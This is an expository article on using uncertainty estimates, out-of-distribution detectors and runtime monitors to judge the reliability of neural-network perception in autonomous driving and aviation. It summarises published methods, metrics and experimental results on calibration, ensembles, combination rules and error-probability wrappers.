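# Using uncertainty and out-of-distribution signals to make perception decisions more reliable in autonomous systems

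## What do uncertainty and out-of-distribution signals add to a perception output?

Perception is the part of an autonomous system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In self-driving cars, and in many drones and robots, a neural network does this. Its *perception output* may be a class label for one object, a set of bounding boxes, a segmentation map that gives every pixel a class, or a position. A wrong output usually has the same form as a right one, so engineers also compute *auxiliary signals* that indicate how far to trust each output. An *uncertainty estimate* is a number or distribution that expresses how likely the output is to be wrong, or how large the error may be. An *out-of-distribution (OOD)* detector is designed to detect inputs that differ, in content or in conditions, from the network's training data. A *runtime monitor* reads such signals during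 operation and reports when the system should not rely on the output.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, a 2020 comparison from the Munich research institute Fraunhofer IKS, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues illustrate the use of such a signal with a classifier that mislabels a pedestrian as a static object. The car drives on if the classifier makes this error with high confidence, but if confidence is low, the monitor can trigger a *fallback*, a simpler or more cautious behaviour such as braking.

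A monitor can accept or reject each perception output by comparing its confidence with a threshold. A wrong output that the monitor accepts is a *missed error*, and a right output that it rejects is a *false alarm*. Suppose a network is right on 950 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 30 of the 50 errors along with 80 correct outputs. The *remaining error rate* (RER), the share of all inputs on which the output is wrong but accepted, is then 2%. The *remaining accuracy rate* (RAR), the share on which it is right and accepted, is 87%. Rejecting every output would reduce the RER to zero, but the vehicle would always be in its fallback. The RER on images also doesn't measure the accident rate, because some perception errors don't lead to a collision and some fallbacks don't prevent one.

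### Softmax scores and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into scores:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities, so engineers commonly read the largest one as the confidence in the label, but the formula doesn't guarantee that this reading is correct. For example, logits of 2 for "static object", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car" give "static object" a score of 67%. Doubling all three logits keeps the ranking the same but raises that score to 87%. The confidence therefore depends on the size of the logits, which is a result of training.

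*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for all }p\in[0,1],$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure the deviation they sort $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_m$ and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by bin size. The result is the expected calibration error:

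$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, which limits its use for a single decision. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which outputs are wrong.

Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. They explain this through the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score for the true class. Once a network labels nearly all training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising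 those scores, say from 0.9 to 0.99, and a large network has the capacity to keep raising them. In one training run, the loss on test images got worse in the late phase while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, although they did not claim causality.

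They also found a correction that takes little compute. *Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one number, which never changes the label. Engineers fit this number, the temperature, on held-out data after training. A temperature of 2 would bring the 87% above back to 67%.

Overconfidence is no longer universal among image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent vision models are often underconfident on data like their training data, and that temperature scaling largely corrects this too. The evidence is less encouraging for models that combine vision with language. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such models stated near-total confidence in objects that were not in the image, and notes that researchers have studied their calibration much less.

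*Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 Fraunhofer IKS white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, points out that engineers calibrate a network for a particular dataset and that the calibration breaks down on inputs too different from it. Softmax makes this worse because the scores must add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Fraunhofer's *Determining uncertainty, part 1* gives the example of a classifier for dogs and domestic cats that receives a picture of a jaguar. "Cat" is the closer of the two wrong answers and may get a very high score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives a road example in which a classifier for pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists may label a deer as a car with high confidence.

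### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

The deer and a blurred pedestrian are hard for different reasons. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) separates the two kinds of uncertainty involved. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion blur. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance about which network weights explain the data, and unlike aleatoric uncertainty, it would shrink with more training data. In the paper's street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high along object boundaries and far from the camera. In one case where the network failed to segment a footpath, epistemic uncertainty was high but aleatoric uncertainty was not.

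A network can learn aleatoric uncertainty without any labels for it. For a measured quantity such as distance, the network outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac12\log\sigma^2 .$$

A larger variance reduces the weight of the error in the first term but increases the second, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error on similar inputs. Object detectors use the same loss for bounding box coordinates to estimate how far the edges of the box may be off, which is called *spatial uncertainty*. This estimate matters for judging how much room a cyclist leaves for a car, even when the label "cyclist" is beyond doubt.

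Aleatoric uncertainty alone does not identify inputs from outside the training data, as Kendall and Gal stress. The network learns to predict the variance from its training images, so if none of them contain a deer, it has no basis for predicting the variance for one.

### How to compute each signal

The simplest monitor thresholds the softmax score. It flags an input $x$ when the largest score does not exceed a limit $\delta$:

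$$g(x;\delta)=\begin{cases}1\ \text{(reject)} & \text{if }\max_k p_k\le\delta\\[2pt]0\ \text{(accept)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A threshold of $\delta=0.7$ would reject the pedestrian labelled "static object" at 67% confidence but accept the same label at 87%. The score requires no extra computation, but any overconfidence in it directly affects the decision.

*Deep ensembles* replace one network by several of the same architecture. Developers train each on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's output is the mean of the $M$ individual score vectors:

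$$\bar p(y=k\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y=k\mid x)$$

The ensemble members tend to agree on familiar inputs. Where the training data did not determine the answer, members with different starting points can give different answers, and the spread among them serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. If engineers leave it on in operation and run the same image several times, each pass uses a different random subset of the network. The formula for the mean is the same, with passes in place of members. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight.

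The mean of an ensemble's scores doesn't show whether its members agree. Suppose two members split their scores between "pedestrian" and "static object". The mean is 50:50 if both give 50:50, but also if one gives 90:10 and the other 10:90. *Mutual information* distinguishes these cases. It is the entropy of the mean minus the members' average entropy, where entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how evenly a set of scores is spread. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the members agree and about 0.37 when they disagree. Agreement on 50:50 suggests that the image is ambiguous, whereas disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

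*Learned confidence* adds a second output $c$ between 0 and 1 to the network. During training, the loss function sees a mixture of the predicted scores $p$ and the true label $y$:

$$p'_k=c\,p_k+(1-c)\,y_k,\qquad L=-\sum_k y_k\log p'_k-\lambda\log c$$

A low $c$ mixes in more of the true label, which reduces the classification loss but increases the last term. Lowering $c$ therefore reduces the total loss only on images where the prediction is likely to be poor. In operation there is no true label to mix in, and the monitor just reads $c$.

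*Evidential networks* replace the softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. Unlike softmax probabilities, these amounts can all be low, which indicates little evidence for any class. They set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $K$ classes and $S=\sum_k(e_k+1)$, the expected probability of class $k$ is $(e_k+1)/S$ and the overall uncertainty is $K/S$. For three classes and no evidence, each class gets one third and the uncertainty is 1. Evidence of 27 for one class and none for the others gives that class 93% and an uncertainty of 0.1.

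The remaining two signals measure distance from the training data. Inside the network every image becomes a vector of features. Developers take the vectors of the training images and compute a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class $c$. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new vector $f$ is

$$d_c=\sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c)} .$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Nitsch and colleagues compute it for the class with the highest softmax score, using the logits as the feature vector, and convert it into a probability with the chi-squared distribution. A deer misclassified as a car should then be far from the training cars even if its softmax score is high.

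*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an image and the copy made by an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Developers train the autoencoder on the same kind of images as the perception network, so it tends to rebuild such images well and others badly. The monitor measures this error without using the perception output.

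| Signal | What the monitor reads | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Largest class score | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Mean and spread over random dropout patterns | About 10 to 100 |
| Deep ensemble | Mean and spread over separate networks | About 5 to 7, one per network |
| Learned confidence | Additional output $c$ | 1 |
| Evidential network | Total evidence | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the training features of the predicted class | 1, plus the distance calculation |
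| Reconstruction error | Difference between image and rebuilt image | 1, plus 1 through the autoencoder |

The ranges for the two sampling methods come from the 2020 benchmark by Henne and colleagues. Five ensemble members gave good results, seven were slightly better, and more gave no further improvement. Dropout worked well with 10 to 20 passes and improved a little up to 100. On a vehicle's computer, each additional pass takes time or hardware that the perception network could otherwise use, so Nitsch and colleagues used only a method that adds no computation at inference. *Distillation* is a compromise in which developers train a single network to imitate an ensemble. The network has to imitate the whole spread of the ensemble's outputs, because imitating only the mean would lose the useful information about how much the members disagree.

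### Outside the domain, unlike the data, or wrong

A vehicle's designers specify an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to operate. A monitor can be designed to detect any of three different problems: the system is outside its ODD, the input does not resemble the training data, or a particular output is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that separate research communities have grown up around each problem and worked largely in isolation. They call monitoring for wrong outputs "out-of-model-scope" monitoring, where the model scope is the set of inputs on which a given network is right.

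Traffic signs show how the three can differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail on a sign that the data covered because of how developers set up the training. A check of the car's location would catch only the Chinese sign, and a check against the training data might catch the rare one. Neither check would catch the error on the sign that the data covered.

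Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a fixed approach cone, which for instance limits distance to 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and roll to at most 10 degrees. It does not use the image. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags values at the extremes of the training range. The wrong-output monitor compares the network's internal features for each detection with those of correct detections in training. Of the 12,212 training images in the public collection they used, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside the ODD, so an image from outside the ODD could closely resemble the original training data. The team removed the images outside the ODD before training.

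A perception system can also misread a familiar scene. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the best classifier on the standard ImageNet test was right on close to 91% of images. The other 9% or so came from the same distribution as the training images, so an ideal OOD detector would accept them all. The mislabelled pedestrian may likewise be standing on an ordinary street in daylight. This is why Henne and colleagues, in their 2020 benchmark, call OOD detection insufficient by itself.

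An unfamiliar scene can also be read correctly. For a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images, people in winter coats are a *semantic shift*, meaning that the class is known but its members look different. If the detector finds them anyway, an OOD alarm makes the car brake even though perception made no error. Night or fog is a *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct label stays the same. Here too, the output may or may not still be correct. An unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong output only when it belongs to a new class. For example, if a segmentation network has no "dog" class, any label it gives to a dog crossing the road is wrong.

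Ferreira and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, whether or not the input is out of distribution. Dario and colleagues go further and reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input alone, such as the brightness check or an autoencoder. They do so because an odd value in the network's features or outputs may come from an unusual image or from an error on a usual one. They therefore class softmax thresholds and Mahalanobis distances as wrong-output monitors, although most of the literature classifies them as OOD detection. Hodge and colleagues keep the broad meaning, which covers unusual inputs, uncertain models and unsafe outputs. A reported "OOD detection rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the experimenters counted as a success.

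### Where the proposal comes from

Researchers began adding failure estimates to vision systems before deep learning. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the idea to an "evaluator" for software that estimates human poses in images. The evaluator learned from the software's past failures to predict whether a new pose estimate was correct. Other groups applied the approach to small drones, predicting from the camera image when navigation would fail. One project decided whether a mobile robot could operate autonomously at a location based on how well pedestrian detection was likely to work there.

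The idea became more urgent after a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception component of a car with assisted driving confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal suggested in 2017 that a high uncertainty on that output might have allowed a better decision, but their experiments on segmentation and depth did not test this. Guo and colleagues proposed that same year that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, also from 2017, gave the most complete early design. It proposed that every component, from perception through prediction to decision, should accept and pass on probabilities instead of fixed answers. In its hypothetical example, a network misses the flashing indicator of an oncoming car. If the network outputs only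 "no indicator", every later component rules out the turn, but if it outputs a probability, the planner still has a reason to wait.

Fraunhofer connected these signals to safety engineering. *Managing Uncertainty of AI-based Perception for Autonomous Systems* (Henne, Schwaiger and Weiß, 2019) proposed using uncertainty to manage safety while the vehicle runs. The 2020 benchmark shared the SafeAI workshop's best-paper award with a proposal to build perceptual uncertainty into formal safety rules for driving. The 2021 white paper by Henne and colleagues combined uncertainty estimates with OOD detection. It proposes a component that weighs these signals at runtime, along with other sensors and monitors, and hands over to a conventional safety path when the network's output seems unreliable. The white paper synthesizes work that others had begun by 2017 and adds the group's own benchmarks. *Assured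 Resilience in Autonomous Systems* (2024), a follow-up from the same project, applied a distilled ensemble and an OOD detector to object detection in driving scenes.

Aravantinos and Schlicht, engineers at the developer Autonomous Intelligent Driving and at Volkswagen, observed in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that papers on uncertainty often cite safety as their motive but seldom work out how the estimates would support safety engineering.

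Since then the idea has spread from driving to aviation, where the European regulator EASA has stressed the need for OOD monitoring. It has also spread to the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, where Hodge and colleagues see uses for OOD detection from data collection to operation. Research has grown unevenly, though. Ferreira and colleagues divide the design of a monitor into five tasks: identifying threats, deriving requirements, detecting errors, reacting to them and evaluating the result. Most of the publications they reviewed deal with detection.

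## How can several signals be combined into one judgement of reliability?

A monitor that reads only one signal can miss a whole kind of failure, because uncertainty estimates mainly catch confusion between known classes, while OOD detectors mainly catch unfamiliar inputs. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of outliers. The Mahalanobis distance found only the cluster far from all the training data. The softmax score found only outliers on or near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier is least confident.

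The softmax score can also fail on both kinds of input. In Corbière's 2022 thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a network labelled a cat on a chair and a picture of a house number as birds, and gave both a higher softmax score than it gave a correct prediction.

Improving one signal can also make another worse. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same network on CIFAR-100. One of them, which mixes pieces of different training images, made it easier to tell handwritten digits from CIFAR-100 photographs but made the softmax score worse at ranking the network's own errors on those photographs.

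### Logical rules and the value of independence

The simplest way to combine signals is with a logical rule. Suppose two independent monitors each miss 20% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of correct outputs. If the system rejects an output when *either* monitor raises an alarm, it misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors but rejects 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of correct outputs. If it rejects an output only when *both* raise an alarm, it misses 1 − 0.8² = 36% of errors but rejects only 0.05² = 0.25% of correct outputs. The table applies these rates to a network that is right on 950 of 1,000 images.

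| Rule | Missed errors | False alarms | RER | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 90.3% |
| Either alarms, independent | 4% | 9.75% | 0.2% | 85.7% |
| Both alarm, independent | 36% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 94.8% |
| Either alarms, misses coincide | 20% | 5 to 10% | 1.0% | 85.5 to 90.3% |

In the last row, both monitors miss the same errors, so the second monitor catches nothing new and can only add false alarms. Real pairs usually lie between independence and this extreme. Two signals computed from the same network can miss the same errors because both depend on the network's features. For example, if a pedestrian in the dark produces almost the same features as an empty road, the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance may both look normal.

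Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, try to make two signals from one network less dependent on each other. They split the feature vector into the part that determines the predicted class's score and the remainder, which doesn't affect that score. One signal measures confidence from the logits, and the other measures whether the remainder points in the direction typical of training images of the predicted class. They put both signals on a common scale and add them. The correlation between the two was 0.30 and 0.40 in the two settings they examined, compared with 0.75 for a rival method that computes both signals from the whole vector.

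They measured the benefit with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a better score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over five combinations of network and dataset, confidence alone reached 80.6%, the second signal alone 81.3% and the sum 84.9%. A smoothed minimum of the two scores, which is closer to a strict rule of raising an alarm when either signal does, reached 83.8%. The method needs no unfamiliar images, and about 13 training images per class were enough on ImageNet. The experiments measured only the detection of unfamiliar images, not how many errors on familiar ones the sum would catch.

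Low correlation between two signals is useful only if both carry information. In another rival method that Yang and colleagues examined, the correlation was close to zero because one signal had fallen to chance level and was adding noise.

Li and colleagues tested the "either" rule on errors and unfamiliar images together. Their monitor accepts an output only if an OOD score and the softmax score both exceed their thresholds. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of familiar images that are both accepted and correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100 mixed with clearly different images, the softmax score alone gave an F1 score of 57.0 out of 100, and adding the best of more than a dozen OOD scores raised this to 59.2. When the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, adding the best OOD score raised F1 only from 67.4 to 67.7.

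These figures are optimistic because the team chose the thresholds on the test images, where adding a second threshold can never lower the best F1 score. In a stricter experiment, they chose the thresholds with one set of unfamiliar images (CIFAR-10) and tested with another (handwritten digits). The combination scored 26.0, compared with 24.4 for the softmax score and 24.9 for the OOD score. The OOD score alone would have reached 30.3 if its threshold had been chosen on the test images. Combining the signals helped less than having the right threshold would have, but developers can't tune a threshold on inputs they haven't foreseen.

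### Combinations that learn from examples

A logical rule can't take into account that one signal is more informative than another. Kaur and colleagues start from an "either" rule that flags an input $x$ if

$$-\sum_{i}p_i\log p_i>\delta_a\quad\text{or}\quad\max_i q_i(x)<\delta_e,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $q_i(x)$ is how common inputs like $x$ are among the training data of that class. The first condition detects class confusion and the second detects a lack of similar training data. For their experiments they replaced the rule with weighted sums. They built two detectors, each with one measure of either kind, and used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to learn how much weight each detector should get.

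On the toy problem, with thresholds that accept 95% of the familiar points, one detector found 62.73% of the outliers, the other 95.91% and the two together 99.55%. Results on photographs were mixed. With a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the combination caught 83% of house-number images, against 73% for the best single method. Images of sea, roads, bees and butterflies were harder to detect because they resemble the known classes ship, automobile and bird. The combination caught 51% of these, against 38% for the best single method. With a different network architecture, it caught only 32% of them, while a single method caught 35%.

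Learning the weights requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which may not resemble what the vehicle will meet. Kaur and colleagues report similar performance when they instead used adversarial images, which are familiar images altered to mislead the network.

*Meta-classification* trains a second model on the perception network's own errors. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, developed it with Volkswagen for segmentation maps. The method first groups connected pixels of the same predicted class into segments, so that one segment might be a pedestrian. For each segment it averages several measures of uncertainty over the pixels, such as the entropy, and adds a measure of shape, the ratio of area to boundary length. A logistic regression then predicts from these numbers whether the segment is a false detection. Its training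 label comes from the *intersection over union*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap K'|}{|k\cup K'|}$$

Here $k$ is the predicted segment and $K'$ is the true region of the same class that it touches. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the predicted segment contains nothing of that class.

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2020) reports results on Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. The second model separated false from real segments with an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for average entropy alone. It classified 81.9% of the segments correctly, compared with 76.3% for entropy alone and 74.9% for naive guessing. A related model that estimated the IoU explained 75% to 81% of its variation, depending on the segmentation network, compared with about 49% for entropy. Because it comes from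 street scenes, this evidence is closer to driving than the tests on small photographs.

The team trained the second model on labelled images from the validation set, not the segmentation network's training set, because a network makes fewer errors on images it has already seen. When labels were scarce, they used the output of a stronger segmentation network instead. In a test on KITTI, a set of driving videos from Karlsruhe, this gave an AUROC of 86.4%, against 88.7% with human labels. With either source of labels, the model learns what past errors looked like and may not recognise new kinds of error.

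A more basic limit is that the second model assesses only segments that the network has predicted, so it has nothing to assess if the network misses a pedestrian completely. *MetaFusion* (2019) addresses this by applying a second decision rule to the same softmax scores. The usual rule picks the class with the highest probability, which favours common classes. The alternative divides each probability by how often the class occurs in the training data and picks the class with the highest ratio. Suppose a pixel gets 95% for "road" and 5% for "pedestrian", and the two classes make up 40% and 1% of the training pixels at that position. The ratios are 2.4 for "road" and 5 for "pedestrian", so the alternative rule picks "pedestrian". This rule finds more rare objects but also reports many that aren't there. Meta-classification then selects which of the additional segments to discard.

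Recent proposals vary what the second model learns from and what it predicts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns human-readable fuzzy rules that describe when perception is untrustworthy. An engineer can check these rules before the car drives, which is difficult with a neural network. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts safety failures of the whole driving system. It converts the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands into fixed-length vectors and combines them into one description of the system's state. Such a monitor could in principle ignore a perception error that doesn't affect the drive. But it needs training data from driving scenarios with known outcomes, which are harder to collect than labelled images.

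### One score for errors and unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers try to design a single score that covers both errors and unfamiliar inputs, which would leave only one threshold to set. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) keeps the softmax score for its information about errors and adds a second quantity that helps identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) derive one score from several layers of an already trained network and use it to detect errors, changes in the data and adversarial attacks.

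*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* builds its score, KLoS, on evidential networks. An ordinary photograph of an animal may contain strong evidence for both "dog" and "wolf", while an unfamiliar image contains a little evidence for each. The two images can have the same softmax score. Their total evidence differs, but the total doesn't indicate whether the evidence is divided between classes.

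KLoS compares the network's whole output with an ideal output for the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\mathrm{KLoS}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\gamma_{\hat y})\bigr)$$

$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs, with $\alpha_k$ equal to the evidence for class $k$ plus 1. The ideal $\gamma_{\hat y}$ has a large value $\tau$ for the predicted class and 1 for all others. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With three classes and an ideal of 27 units of evidence for the predicted class, $\tau=28$. An output that matches this ideal has a KLoS of 0. KLoS rises to about 17 if the network divides the same 27 units equally between two classes, and to about 34 if it produces no evidence. More evidence than the ideal also raises the score, which is useful because unfamiliar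 images don't reliably produce less evidence than familiar ones unless the network was trained on unfamiliar images.

KLoS can miss confident errors, because the network's output can be close to the ideal output for the wrong class, which makes KLoS low. Corbière therefore trains a second network, KLoSNet, to predict the distance to the ideal output for the *true* class. KLoSNet learns this from the labelled training images and needs no unfamiliar ones.

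Corbière tested KLoSNet on detecting errors and unfamiliar images together, repeating the errors until the two groups were equally large. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from a similar collection, KLoSNet's AUROC was 81.8%, compared with 79.6% for the best alternative and 75.2% for the softmax score. The Mahalanobis distance was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar images alone. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with pictures of scenes, it reached 71.1% and KLoSNet 68.4%, but KLoSNet was slightly ahead on the combined task, at 83.0% against 82.4%. These tests used photographs of 32 by 32 pixels rather than driving scenes.

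### Wrappers that estimate an error probability

A safety engineer needs to know how often an output with a KLoS of 17 is wrong, which the score does not directly show. The *uncertainty wrapper*, developed at Fraunhofer IESE, is designed to provide this information. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how the wrapper treats the perception network as a black box and divides the possible causes of error into three groups. *Model fit* covers the limits of the network itself, such as those caused by too little training data. *Input quality* covers conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. *Scope compliance* covers whether the system is inside its ODD.

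For input quality, a decision tree sorts images by their conditions into groups with similar error rates, for example images with heavy rain and a dirty lens. The developers then count the network's errors in each group on separate calibration images and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate. At runtime, the wrapper looks up the bound for the current image's group and combines it with the estimate for scope compliance.

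The bound depends on the amount of data as well as on the network. If a group contains 200 independent images without any error, the upper bound on its error rate at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%. Lowering the bound to 0.7% takes almost 1,000 such images. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per group and used the same 99.9% confidence level. Their calibration images came from 392 series, each showing one physical sign, and they used every series 28 times with different simulated conditions. Many images in a group are therefore not independent, so the true confidence may be lower than stated. The bound also assumes that the calibration conditions represent those on the road, which the team approximated by drawing the conditions from German weather records and street locations.

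They left the scope model out of this study and used only images from inside the intended scope. *SafeML*, which Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop, could fill that gap. It compares a window of recent inputs with the training data, so it judges the situation instead of a single image. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{train}}(x)-F_{\text{window}}(x)\bigr|$$

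$F(x)$ is the share of images for which a given feature is at most $x$, and $D$ is the largest gap between the two curves. SafeML averages $D$ over several features. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) stresses that the method assumes a comprehensive and representative training dataset. If the training data lack ordinary night scenes, SafeML will treat every night scene as unusual.

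The original SafeML gave only a yes-or-no answer. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) convert the distance into a number between 0 and 1 that a wrapper could use. They corrupted some traffic-sign images with artificial fog and frost, then formed batches of 50 images with an increasing share of wrong outputs. A curve fitted to these batches gives the expected share of errors for each distance.

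They then rejected every batch with an estimate above 0.5 and counted a rejection as correct if at least half of the labels in the batch were wrong. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and new images corrupted by fog and frost, the method rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one. With frost and snow, it rejected 14, including 7 false alarms, and missed 3. With two kinds of blur, both absent from calibration, it rejected 13, including 5 false alarms, and missed none. False alarms seem to become more common when the conditions differ from those used for calibration, though the numbers are small. The standard is lenient, since a batch with 20 wrong labels out of 50 counts as acceptable.

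Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) demonstrates the estimate on whole datasets. Ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, batches of similar photographs scored up to 0.15, and batches of Cityscapes street scenes scored between 0.43 and 0.47. A threshold of 0.5 would have accepted all the street scenes. That would be a mistake if the detector worked poorly on them, but the demonstration didn't measure its performance.

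A window of 50 images is suited to detecting gradual changes such as fog, but not single objects. At ten images per second, the window takes five seconds to fill, and a deer that appears in three of the images hardly changes the distribution. SafeML therefore needs a second signal for individual outputs, which the wrapper's other parts could provide. But the two studies tested the parts separately, so they give no error rate for the combination.

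### Combining over time

A car usually sees the same traffic sign in many consecutive images, and a monitor can combine them so that one misread image doesn't determine the result. Groß and colleagues tested this on series of ten images taken as a car approaches a sign. The network mislabelled 7.89% of the individual images. A majority vote over all images of the sign so far, with ties going to the most recent label, reduced this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The vote made no difference for the first two images. The method also needs a tracker that detects when the camera is seeing a different sign.

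Estimating the uncertainty of the vote's result is harder. If each of three images has a 10% chance of being misclassified and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if the error is caused by dirt on the sign, which appears in every image, all three are wrong together and the chance stays near 10%. The team compared four ways of combining the individual estimates using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct label). The last column shows the part of the score that comes from understating uncertainty.

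| Combined uncertainty | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Learned from the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product, which assumes independence, has a better Brier score than the highest estimate but is by far the most overconfident of the four methods. This makes it the most dangerous choice here. A method can therefore score well on average and still make the kind of error that matters most for safety. Taking the highest estimate is safe but so cautious that it loses much of the benefit of the vote.

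The learned version adds four facts about the series to the wrapper's decision tree: the share of images that agree with the vote, the length of the series, the number of different labels so far, and the summed certainty of the images that agree. The share of agreeing images and their summed certainty were enough to reach the best score. For 65.9% of the cases, the wrapper could bound the error probability at 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. Without information from earlier images, the lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases.

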